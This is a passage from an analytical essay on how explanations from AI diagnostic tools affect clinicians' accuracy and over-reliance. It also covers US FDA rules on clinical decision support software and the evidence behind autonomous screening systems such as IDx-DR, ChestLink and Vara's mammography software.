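Reasoning had a total advantage of 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis. More than half of that came from GPT-4 getting one more case right when the researchers asked it to reason step by step. The rest came from radiologists accepting correct diagnoses slightly more often. They may also have corrected a slightly larger share of the model's errors, but it got only four cases wrong with reasoning and five without, which is too few to tell.

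Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. Radiologists given the model's reasoning rejected about 70 percent of its wrong diagnoses. But the model alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, including this one, so they can have found the right diagnosis in at most about 30 percent of the readings where the model was wrong.

When the diagnosis was right, the radiologists followed it at least as often when the explanation contained errors as when it didn't. They may have recognised the disease themselves and paid little attention to the text, or a detailed explanation may be persuasive even when parts of it are wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Umerenkov and others in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

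Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways to separate the effect of the reasoning from the model's higher accuracy. They first adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, and the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the plain diagnosis. They then kept only the cases where the diagnosis and explanation were correct in all three formats or incorrect in all three. On these cases, reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The radiologists' accuracy was 94.0 percent with reasoning, 95.8 percent with the list, 89.6 percent with the plain diagnosis and 77.6 percent without help.

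The researchers point out that the second analysis excludes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also provides little evidence about catching errors, because the percentages fit a set of just eight cases, and with accuracy this high the model was probably right in nearly all of them. The first analysis is more favourable to reasoning, but it can't rule out that the 23 radiologists in that group were already better, because nobody measured their accuracy beforehand. When the researchers adjusted for participants' experience and computer skills, the advantage over the plain diagnosis was 7.0 points, which fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

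On cases in their own subspecialty, radiologists were 13.0 points more accurate with the model's reasoning than without help, so the AI was useful even to people who knew the subject well. The diagnosis alone raised their accuracy by 7.9 points, just short of statistical significance. That leaves about 5 points for the reasoning, though some of this presumably reflects the model's better diagnoses. Like most of the earlier experiments, this one tested knowledge of radiology rather than familiarity with the tool.

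The clearest finding is that the ranked list led to by far the most over-reliance, even though doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. The right diagnosis was first on the list in 13 of the 20 cases and second in another three, so radiologists could sometimes have found it by looking past the first item. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, which discourages radiologists from considering others.

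### What a better model would change

This experiment used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, and newer models are much better at reading scans. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of 50 difficult cases, the best model, GPT-5, scored 30 percent, compared with 45 percent for trainees and 83 percent for qualified radiologists. Within three months, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than the trainees. In a second version of the test, with 200 cases, the most accurate models came close to the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

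But results vary with the task. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own radiology model, none of the general-purpose models passed any of 70 mock papers based on a British radiology exam.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected 7.6 percent of its correct diagnoses. At that rate, their review of a model that was right 95 percent of the time would lower accuracy even if they corrected all its errors. With such a model, an explanation that merely persuaded them to agree would improve their results on average. For a similar reason, Spitzer and colleagues think even the ranked list might suit a sufficiently accurate model.

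Such a policy is risky if the remaining errors are serious and sound convincing. The second version of the radiology test penalises confident mistakes and accepts "don't know" as an answer. On this measure the best model scored 758 out of 2,000 and the radiologists 988.7, a much wider gap than in accuracy alone. Better reasoning could make the remaining errors easier to spot or more persuasive, and we can't tell which from an experiment with GPT-4.

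Models sometimes do better alone than with a doctor. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to a language model and some without. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with access and 74 percent for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access.

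### Explanations that a person can check

Explanations often fail to improve decisions. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person check whether the answer is right.

Their main example is a maze. Suppose a program reports that the maze has a way out. A person who sees only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person can trace it. Finding a path may take a long search, but checking one only requires following it. The person can accept the answers that pass and spend time only on the mazes where the program failed. Together they can then be more accurate than either alone, even if the program is worse than the person on average. A failed check shows only that the explanation is wrong, though. If the path runs through a wall, there may still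 be another way out.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation let people check the AI's answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with AI outperformed both people alone and AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, people working with AI did not outperform both. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations could be checked after the results were already public. Very few of the experiments involved medicine.

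They describe two ways an explanation can mislead. The AI may give a believable reason for a wrong answer, so the person has no cause to suspect it. Or it may give a bad reason for a correct answer, so the person rejects the answer or has to solve the problem from scratch. For a single decision, they think it matters more that a person can check the explanation than that it is faithful.

The argument fits the Johns Hopkins results for boxes fairly well. A box lets a radiologist confirm that something is there but not what it is, which may be why boxes did not make physicians better at rejecting wrong advice.

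Ranked lists are a harder case. Fok and Weld imagine a person trying to find the nearest of three exits from a maze. They predict that drawing the path to one exit would not help, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would. A list that justifies five diagnoses resembles the drawing of all three paths. But a person can't measure the claim that a disease is "less likely" as they could measure and compare the paths, and the right diagnosis may be missing from the list.

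Readers can check some of the steps in a model's reasoning without expertise. For the woman with the eye tumour, most steps repeated facts from the case description, such as the growths in her liver. Anyone could confirm those facts, but they do not settle the diagnosis. Only someone with medical knowledge can judge the decisive step, the inference from these facts to melanoma. Fok and Weld note that checking always depends on such knowledge. If so, written reasoning may be more useful to experts than to novices, even though experts need it less.

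In *Explainable AI And Visual Reasoning*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2023) observed 13 radiologists and trainees explaining chest X-rays as if to colleagues or students. They typically pointed to a region, named what was visible there and then inferred a disease, expressing uncertainty along the way. They gave every kind of information to every audience, including experienced colleagues. This suggests that a model's reasoning would be easier to check if it tied each step to a place on the scan. Neither a bare box nor GPT-4's text in the eye tumour case did this.

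Fok and Weld also describe an expert who can do without an explanation. Experienced photographers know that a camera's automatic exposure goes wrong in snow, so they override it there. Beaudouin and colleagues imagine a radiologist in the same position.

#### A test with citations

A cited source should be one of the easiest explanations to check, because the reader can compare it with the answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, at first alone. They then saw a language model's answer with excerpts from guidelines, textbooks or case reports, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

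The radiologists' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that the model alone was right in 87.5 percent of the same readings, so here too the physicians did worse than the advice they received. Their final answer was right about 90 percent of the time after correct advice and 34 percent after wrong advice.

When physicians started out wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer in 76.9 percent of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34.0 percent if they did not. When they started out right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for the model's, but in only 8 of 23 if they did. This suggests that checking the sources helped physicians when it exposed a lack of support, and hurt them when a source appeared to back a wrong answer. However, these are associations, and the second pair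 of figures rests on only 48 decisions. Physicians who saw support for a wrong answer may have been less sure of their own to begin with. The result is still a problem for a simple version of the verifiability argument, because a reader can check that a source supports an answer without knowing whether the answer is right.

### Advice with deliberate errors

Researchers can measure the effect of wrong advice more directly by planting errors at random. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70 percent did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.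 For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

Reviewers scored the quality of the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9 percent for physicians given error-free advice and 73.3 percent for those given faulty advice on three cases, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the whole loss came from those three cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

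Training did not make these physicians immune to faulty advice, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also had no group without AI. Physicians given faulty advice received three wrong recommendations in place of three correct ones, so some of the difference may be lost help rather than harm. Experience may offer more protection than a short course. In a 2026 study of ten readers at Seoul National University Hospital, good written rationales increased the uptake of correct advice but seemed to encourage over-reliance, and the researchers suggested that expertise may protect against persuasive errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*.

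Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a possible safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, averaged from three language models of different families and shown as a traffic light and a number. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

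The cues didn't explain how ChatGPT had reached its answer. The traffic light is closer to verification, since its ratings came from several models and it showed physicians which recommendations to examine. The accuracy figure is a small piece of global explanation. Every physician in the second group saw both cues, so we can't tell from the trial which one helped. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because other models may easily detect an error inserted by a researcher but may make the same mistakes that a model makes by itself, in which case the light would be green despite the error.

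## The US rule that clinicians must be able to review the basis of software advice

Fok and Weld argued that an explanation helps only if it lets a person check the answer. US law applies a similar test to medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, excludes some software that advises health professionals from the legal definition of a medical device if the professional can review the basis for the advice. Such software doesn't need the clearance or approval that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for many devices.

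The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
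3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when making a decision about a patient.

The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers can satisfy the statute in other ways. Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device and falls under FDA oversight.

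The fourth criterion is close to a legal definition of the adviser role. Beaudouin and colleagues suggested that experts might need less explanation, but the statute requires both expertise and explanation. Software that advises patients directly fails the third criterion, however clear its explanations are. Congress seems to have assumed that an explanation protects only people who know enough to judge it.

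### What developers should disclose

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- the intended use, including which professionals and patients it is for
- the medical information it needs as input, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have
- a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
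- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown (for example, because data are missing or corrupted)

The first three items are global explanations. The description of the data should let doctors judge whether the data represent their patients, and the validation results should show them where the software performs unevenly or remains untested. A doctor who understood all this would know much of what the radiologist described by Beaudouin and colleagues knows about a tool, though from documents rather than experience.

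The fourth item concerns the particular case, but it is mostly context for the doctor's own judgement. FDA adds that it helps to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's record to the criteria in a guideline. That is a local explanation, but it doesn't require explaining how the model works internally. In FDA's 2022 webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software*, an official stressed that even software built on deep neural networks can qualify. At FDA's March 2026 town hall *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, another official gave a similar answer about large language models, provided they sufficiently enable independent review. The official did not explain what would be sufficient for a language model and referred developers to the general recommendations.

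To avoid information overload, the 2026 guidance also recommends that developers put the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available as needed. This is sensible because few doctors will read a validation report between appointments. But the criterion depends on whether the developer intends the software to let doctors review the basis for its advice, and doctors may not actually do so. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to test usability, but FDA makes no specific recommendations on what the tests should show. A developer could therefore meet the criterion without evidence that the disclosures help doctors catch errors.

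### Two similar programs with different legal status

Two of the guidance's examples are almost identical. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer patient, and the other ranks authorised treatments for a patient with depression. Both analyse the outcomes reported in a database of clinical studies, using the diagnosis and demographic details in the patient's record.

| | Cancer program | Depression program |
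|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | Stated | Stated |
| Information taken from the record | Stated | Stated |
| Time and training to assess the studies | Expected | Expected |
| Full reports of the studies | Identified for the doctor | Not available |
| Studies that best match this patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings and contraindications | Shown | Not shown |
| Legal status | Not a device | Device |

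The programs use the same general method, and neither developer has to disclose the code. Their status under the rule differs because only the cancer doctor can trace the ranking back to the studies and consider whether they apply to the patient. The cancer program's explanation is closer to the drawn path in Fok and Weld's maze example, which lets a person check the answer.

Even so, FDA's description of the cancer program does not mention any test of whether its rankings lead to better treatment. Sources can also mislead physicians, who in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues often abandoned a correct answer when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one. The cancer doctor has better material to check than the depression doctor, but the example doesn't show how often either would catch a bad ranking.

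A third example shows that general information may not be enough. A program uses the patient's record and the radiologist's written findings to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer summarises the program's performance and discloses that it learned from 100,000 cases at ten clinical sites. The program still fails the fourth criterion because the doctor can't tell which information it takes from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate and representative data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

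### Why a radiologist's tool is always a device

Software that analyses scans fails the first criterion, whatever explanation it offers. The FDA counts even enhancing an image or measuring something in it as analysis. A phone photograph of a mole counts as a medical image if software examines it for signs of cancer. Software that analyses heart-rhythm waveforms, genetic sequences or readings from a continuous glucose monitor fails for similar reasons.

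In one of the guidance's examples, software examines an abnormality in an image and gives the doctor a prioritised list of possible diagnoses. FDA says only that the software fails the first two criteria, and it tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion not mentioned. The software is therefore a device even though it presumably lets the doctor review the basis for its list.

In practice, a program can avoid device regulation if it works from a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnosis, based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalise. If the same program also analyses the scan, the FDA will regulate it as a device.

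This difference is hard to justify by how easily doctors can check the advice. A radiologist can compare a marked nodule with the scan immediately, while a doctor with a ranked list of drugs may have to read several studies. The reason given in the guidance is that products of this kind have been regulated as devices for many years. A better reason is that in most of the experiments with radiologists, readers missed many of the software's errors even with the scan in front of them, so it makes sense to have such tools tested before doctors use them.

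### When there is no time to review

FDA says software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's advice. In its guidance, FDA links this to automation bias, which it says includes following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA says this bias increases in urgent situations, when people can't adequately consider other information.

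Several of the guidance's examples differ mainly in urgency:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

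Software that raises an alarm for a stroke or sepsis is also a device. A better explanation would not change the status of any program in the right-hand column.

FDA has not defined "time-critical". At the 2022 webinar, a questioner from Duke proposed having an algorithm predict far enough ahead to give a provider time to read the relevant literature, and asked whether FDA had a number of hours or days in mind. An FDA official replied that there was no single cut-off, because the answer depends on factors such as the clinical condition and the setting. At the 2026 town hall, FDA added that some predictions of harm within 24 hours could still qualify, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. FDA's examples only partly clarify the term. One program in the guidance uses readings such as daily heart rate and blood pressure to predict whether a heart failure patient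 will need hospital care. FDA treats it as time-critical but doesn't say how far ahead it predicts.

### What changed from 2022

The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, FDA read the third criterion as requiring a list of options. Officials at the FDA webinar argued that users who see only one output are more likely to accept it without considering other information. The law firm Covington points out that FDA's reading seemed to force developers to list alternatives even when only one option was clinically appropriate.

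Under the 2026 guidance, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. A program can now recommend one specific antibiotic, for example, or give a single risk score. FDA has not changed its reading of the statute, so this software is still legally a device and its developers depend on the agency's continued leniency. The guidance also does not explain how to establish that only one option is appropriate.

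FDA has changed its treatment of one kind of cancer software more fundamentally. In 2022, its examples of devices included a program that used a patient's diagnosis and biopsy results to identify a specific approved chemotherapy drug. In 2026, FDA added an example of a program that uses the same kinds of information to identify a patient as belonging to the group for which such a drug is approved. This program is not a device if it meets the fourth criterion.

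The ranked list led to the most over-reliance in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, which makes the old preference for lists look doubtful. One experiment with a few wrong answers isn't conclusive, but it is a reason not to assume that a list protects doctors.

The other changes are smaller. In 2022, time pressure counted against software under both the third and fourth criteria, and now it counts only under the fourth. A version issued on 6 January 2026 still mentioned it under the third, but FDA corrected this on 29 January. The change has little effect on which programs are devices, but it makes clearer that urgent software is a device because the doctor cannot review its advice in time. It also means that urgent software can't benefit from the leeway for single recommendations, which applies only to software that meets the fourth criterion.

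FDA has also relaxed its test for medical information under the second criterion. In 2022, it asked whether clinicians would normally discuss the information with each other or with patients. Information that fails this test can now qualify if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to care. Covington concludes that the revision is helpful but not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

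### The dispute over the rule

Critics object most to the treatment of urgent decisions. The regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson, quoted in BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*, argued in 2022 that Congress did not mention time pressure in the statute, and that FDA's additions overly restricted developers and physicians. The 2026 revision answers this objection in part, since software can hardly enable a review that nobody has time to do. But one could also read the fourth criterion as a requirement about what the software discloses, regardless of how much time the doctor has.

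The law firm Cooley notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work and that FDA still supports its concern with a single aeronautics paper from 2004. That is weak support for a rule about medicine. The experiments in the previous two sections are much better evidence that doctors over-rely on software, but none of them compared hurried doctors with unhurried ones. Urgency plausibly makes the problem worse, but this needs a direct test in clinics.

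The case for the rule doesn't depend entirely on that claim. Someone should be able to catch a program's mistakes, and if the doctor can't do it at the time, the regulator can at least examine the program beforehand. In the formula from the first section, haste probably lowers *c*, the share of wrong-advice cases in which the doctor is still right. Patients then depend more on *a*, the accuracy of the advice, which testing before use can measure. Hospitals can still use software for urgent decisions under the rule, and developers of slower, more transparent tools are spared the cost of device regulation.

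I find the rule weakest where it grants the exemption.

Developers describe their own validation results, FDA does not have to check them before the software goes on sale, and the doctor may never read them. As a safeguard, Congress allowed the health secretary to return a program to device status, after giving notice and taking comments, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

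### Software whose role can change mid-conversation

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, about software that can produce open-ended text and other content. The paper proposes grading the software's risk by how independently it directs or takes action and by how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) illustrates degrees of independence with a program that gives a cardiovascular risk score and one that directs a patient to seek emergency care.

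On the first scale, the move from adviser to delegate is gradual. That suits chatbots, which may begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation goes on. A developer's description of the intended use may therefore not match the role the software ends up playing. The paper also raises the possibility that patients are less able than professionals to judge whether an output is reliable, and it includes a question about differences between generalists and specialists. Arnold & Porter see a link to the fourth criterion, which also depends on what the user knows.

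The discussion paper does not change the January guidance. It drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) says that formal policy could be months or years away and that the discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices.

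## Screening systems that report without a doctor

Software that analyses medical images always counts as a device in the US, so a company needs FDA authorisation before it can remove the doctor from the reading. In April 2018, IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It uses photographs taken in a primary care office to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans.

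Radiologists who review an image themselves catch some of a system's errors, though far from all. Nobody reviews IDx-DR's readings before they take effect, so its safety depends on what testing established beforehand and on what happens to patients it can't assess.

### The trial behind IDx-DR

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The employees who photographed their eyes had never done this before and received four hours of training. IDx, which makes the system, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied IDx access to both the software and the results until the data were final.

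A certified photographer then took a second, wider set of images of each participant and scanned the retina's thickness. Expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the system's output. Participants counted as having the disease if it was "more than mild" in at least one eye, the level at which US ophthalmologists recommend considering treatment.

Among participants with complete results, IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The official figures, from a statistical model, are a sensitivity of 87.2 percent (confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2) and a specificity of 90.7 percent (88.3 to 92.7). The specificity is adjusted because the team recruited extra high-risk patients to get enough cases. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent.

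The same counts show how reliable each result was for patients in the trial. A positive result was wrong for 65 of the 238 people who received one, or just over one in four. A negative result was wrong for 25 of 581, or about one in 23. False positives are easier to correct because an eye specialist examines everyone with a positive result, while negative results aren't checked until the next screening.

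These error rates look better when compared with the alternatives. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, so for many the alternative is no examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which an autonomous system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100 percent.

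An almost identical version of IDx-DR reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues think the trial figure was lower because the reference images covered more of the retina, novices took the photographs, and the patients were less selected. The system missed about 13 cases in 100 in the trial, compared with the 3 in 100 expected from the laboratory figure.

### When the system cannot grade an image

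IDx-DR checks whether the photographs are adequate before it analyzes them for disease. If they aren't, it reports whether the problem is the field of view or the image quality, and the operator tries again. After three failed attempts, the system recommends drops to widen the pupils, and the operator can try three more times. In the trial, about 65 percent of participants needed only one round of photographs and 24 percent needed the drops.

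This feedback is a useful local explanation because the operator can act on it immediately. The system gives no reasons for the diagnosis itself and reports only whether it has detected more than mild disease.

The system gave no diagnosis for 33 of the 852 participants whom the Wisconsin readers had graded. Ten of the 33 had the disease, a slightly higher share than among the other participants, so a clinic should not treat a missing result as reassuring. Referring all 33 to a specialist would have given those ten a chance of a diagnosis.

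A regulator should also ask whether a system fails to assess some groups more often than others, because its accuracy figures cover only the people it can assess. In the IDx-DR study, Black participants made up 28 percent of the 819 people in the accuracy analysis but 47 percent of the 73 people left out of it. However, Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, and most of the 73 lacked a grade from the Wisconsin centre, not a diagnosis from IDx-DR.

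### Detectors for named lesions

Most of what doctors know about IDx-DR's reasoning comes from its design. Separate detectors search for the signs that ophthalmologists use to diagnose retinopathy, including tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into one result. The developers trained the detectors on more than a million image patches.

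Abràmoff and colleagues expect this design to reduce racial bias, because the signs are the same in all ethnic groups. The trial found no significant effect of race, ethnicity or sex on sensitivity, although 198 cases are too few to rule out modest differences.

The detectors also help to explain errors. IDx-DR raised more false alarms in people under 65, probably because younger eyes often have a shiny membrane that can look like fatty deposits. This global explanation is of little use to a patient waiting for a result, but the developer can use it to fix the weakness and a regulator can use it to decide what to test.

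### Limits of use, and who is liable

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, so its accuracy figures do not show how well the system works for them.

A negative result also does not rule out other eye diseases. Eleven participants had an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma, and IDx-DR gave six of them a negative result. It also gave a negative result to 13 of the 26 participants with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. IDx-DR is designed to detect only diabetic eye disease, so these results were not errors, but an eye specialist might have noticed the signs of other diseases.

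When the equipment changes, the old evidence may no longer apply. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new version that works with a cheaper handheld camera and one photograph per eye instead of two. The company tested it in a separate trial at eight clinics in 2023.

Makers of advisory software usually make the clinician responsible for any decision based on it, which makes little sense when the clinician never interprets the image. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) reports that IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract, and calls this exceptional. The arrangement gives the company a financial reason to keep the system accurate, and spares primary care doctors from liability for readings that few of them could check.

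### Reporting only the normal images

The autonomous systems certified in Europe for X-rays and mammograms do less than IDx-DR, because they report only images they classify as normal. The first was ChestLink, a chest X-ray program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, which received its CE mark, the European certification for medical devices, in 2022. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, ChestLink issues a final report if it is highly confident that an X-ray shows no abnormality, and leaves all other X-rays to the hospital's radiologist.

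Oxipit writes that ChestLink must determine "without any doubt" that the patient is healthy. In practice, the required confidence depends on the threshold the developer sets. Oxipit (2022) announced that ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8 percent and a specificity of 36.4 percent on 10,000 primary care X-rays from Oulu, Finland. The program therefore cleared just over a third of the normal X-rays and passed on almost all of the abnormal ones.

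Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 X-rays are abnormal, a low share even for primary care. At the Finnish rates, ChestLink would clear about 291 normal X-rays and 0.4 abnormal ones, so roughly one in 730 of its reports would be wrong. Radiologists would read the remaining 708.

A system that cleared more X-rays would save more work but would probably miss more disease. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities* (2025), ChestEye, another Oxipit product, found no abnormality in 83 percent of normal X-rays, but also in 93 of the 263 abnormal ones. The comparison is rough because the two products have different purposes and the studies used different patients and definitions. Still, the result suggests that an advisory product should be reset and retested before it reports by itself.

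#### Breast screening

Vara (2026), a company in Berlin, announced on 2 September that it had received a CE certificate for its AI system to report mammograms as normal without a radiologist. The system may do this only for examinations that it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads every other examination. The certificate covers organised screening programmes but not women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Each country's guidelines still determine whether a programme can use the system this way.

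Such systems could greatly reduce radiologists' workload, because European programmes generally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and Vara estimates that about 97 percent of mammograms are normal.

The public evidence for Vara's system is weaker than for IDx-DR. Vara cites PRAIM, a German study of more than 460,000 women, in which radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it. But as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested the AI as support for radiologists, who chose when to use it. It did not test the AI working without a radiologist. Vara's announcement doesn't estimate how many cancers the system would report as normal, which is the figure a screening programme most needs.

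### What replaces the expert's check

When a system handles only some of the cases, its average accuracy across all of them matters less than its accuracy on the ones it keeps. Let *q* be the share of cases it keeps and *s* its accuracy on them, and let *h* be the radiologists' accuracy on the rest. Together they have an accuracy of

q·s + (1 − q)·h

If radiologists would have an accuracy of *r* on the cases that the system keeps, then having them read everything gives

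q·r + (1 − q)·h

Delegation is therefore at least as accurate if *s* is no lower than *r* and *h* stays the same. This standard is demanding because the system keeps the easiest cases, and radiologists should do well on those too.

*h* may also fall. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, warn that radiologists could tire faster if their remaining cases are mostly difficult ones. They could also lose their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like, and trainees would see too few normal ones. Nash and colleagues suggest putting some normal X-rays back on radiologists' lists.

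Testing a program at each hospital can show whether *s* is high enough for the patients it will serve. Oxipit first runs ChestLink on a hospital's old X-rays, then in the background while radiologists report as usual, and investigates any disagreements. ChestLink reports by itself only after both stages.

Errors are harder to detect when radiologists no longer read the X-rays. Hospitals normally check quality by comparing one reader's reports with another's, which they can't do when only the software has read an X-ray. Nash and colleagues propose having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the system has cleared. They think hospitals would learn too little from reports of harm alone, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

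The audit sample would have to be large. If the system is wrong about one in every 730 X-rays it clears, a hospital would have to re-read about 7,300 of them to find ten errors, even if its radiologists caught every one. A smaller audit could reveal a serious breakdown but not a gradual decline.

As a safeguard, Vara tracks each site's mammography equipment, cancer detection rate and recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests), among other signals. If these move outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. This should catch sudden faults, such as a new machine that produces unfamiliar images, but it is less suited to finding a few extra missed cancers. At a site that normally detects 60 cancers a year, the number would vary by about eight either way by chance, so a loss of five could easily go unnoticed.

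I would therefore want both kinds of check. Monitoring can respond within days, while re-reading shows directly whether the cleared images are normal.

### What patients and referring doctors should know

A patient with a "normal" image may still be ill. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. A radiologist who knows the patient's history can recommend one. Oxipit acknowledges that its program considers only the image.

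The doctor who requested the X-ray needs to know that no radiologist has read it and that the software did not take the symptoms into account. The doctor also needs to know what the developer counts as normal, because no standard definition exists. Some studies count an X-ray as normal only if it shows no chronic change, while others allow minor findings. In the workflow that Nash and colleagues propose, the doctor can ask a radiologist to review any X-ray that the AI has reported.

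This remains a proposal in the UK, where medical radiation rules require a human to sign off each report. Patients may also be reluctant. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 percent of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5 percent endorsed autonomous AI. They recommend that hospitals label AI reports, explain the benefits and limits, let patients opt out, and tell them who is responsible and how to get a specialist's opinion.

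*The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (Gerdes, 2024) discusses Ploug and Holm's proposal that patients should have a right to contest an AI diagnosis. Patients would be entitled to information about the data, the risk of bias, the system's accuracy and its role in the decision. Gerdes objects that most patients could not judge whether a dataset was adequate, and that the extra information might overwhelm them while they are trying to understand their own condition. She thinks the framework better suits the experts who assess a system before a hospital adopts it.

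This seems right for most of the technical detail, but the right to contest has a more basic problem in screening. Someone with a false positive will probably learn of the error from a specialist, while someone with a false negative has no reason to contest the result. This person would benefit most from a plain statement that the test misses some cases and covers only certain diseases, with advice to see a doctor about any symptoms whatever the result.

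### Is validation enough?

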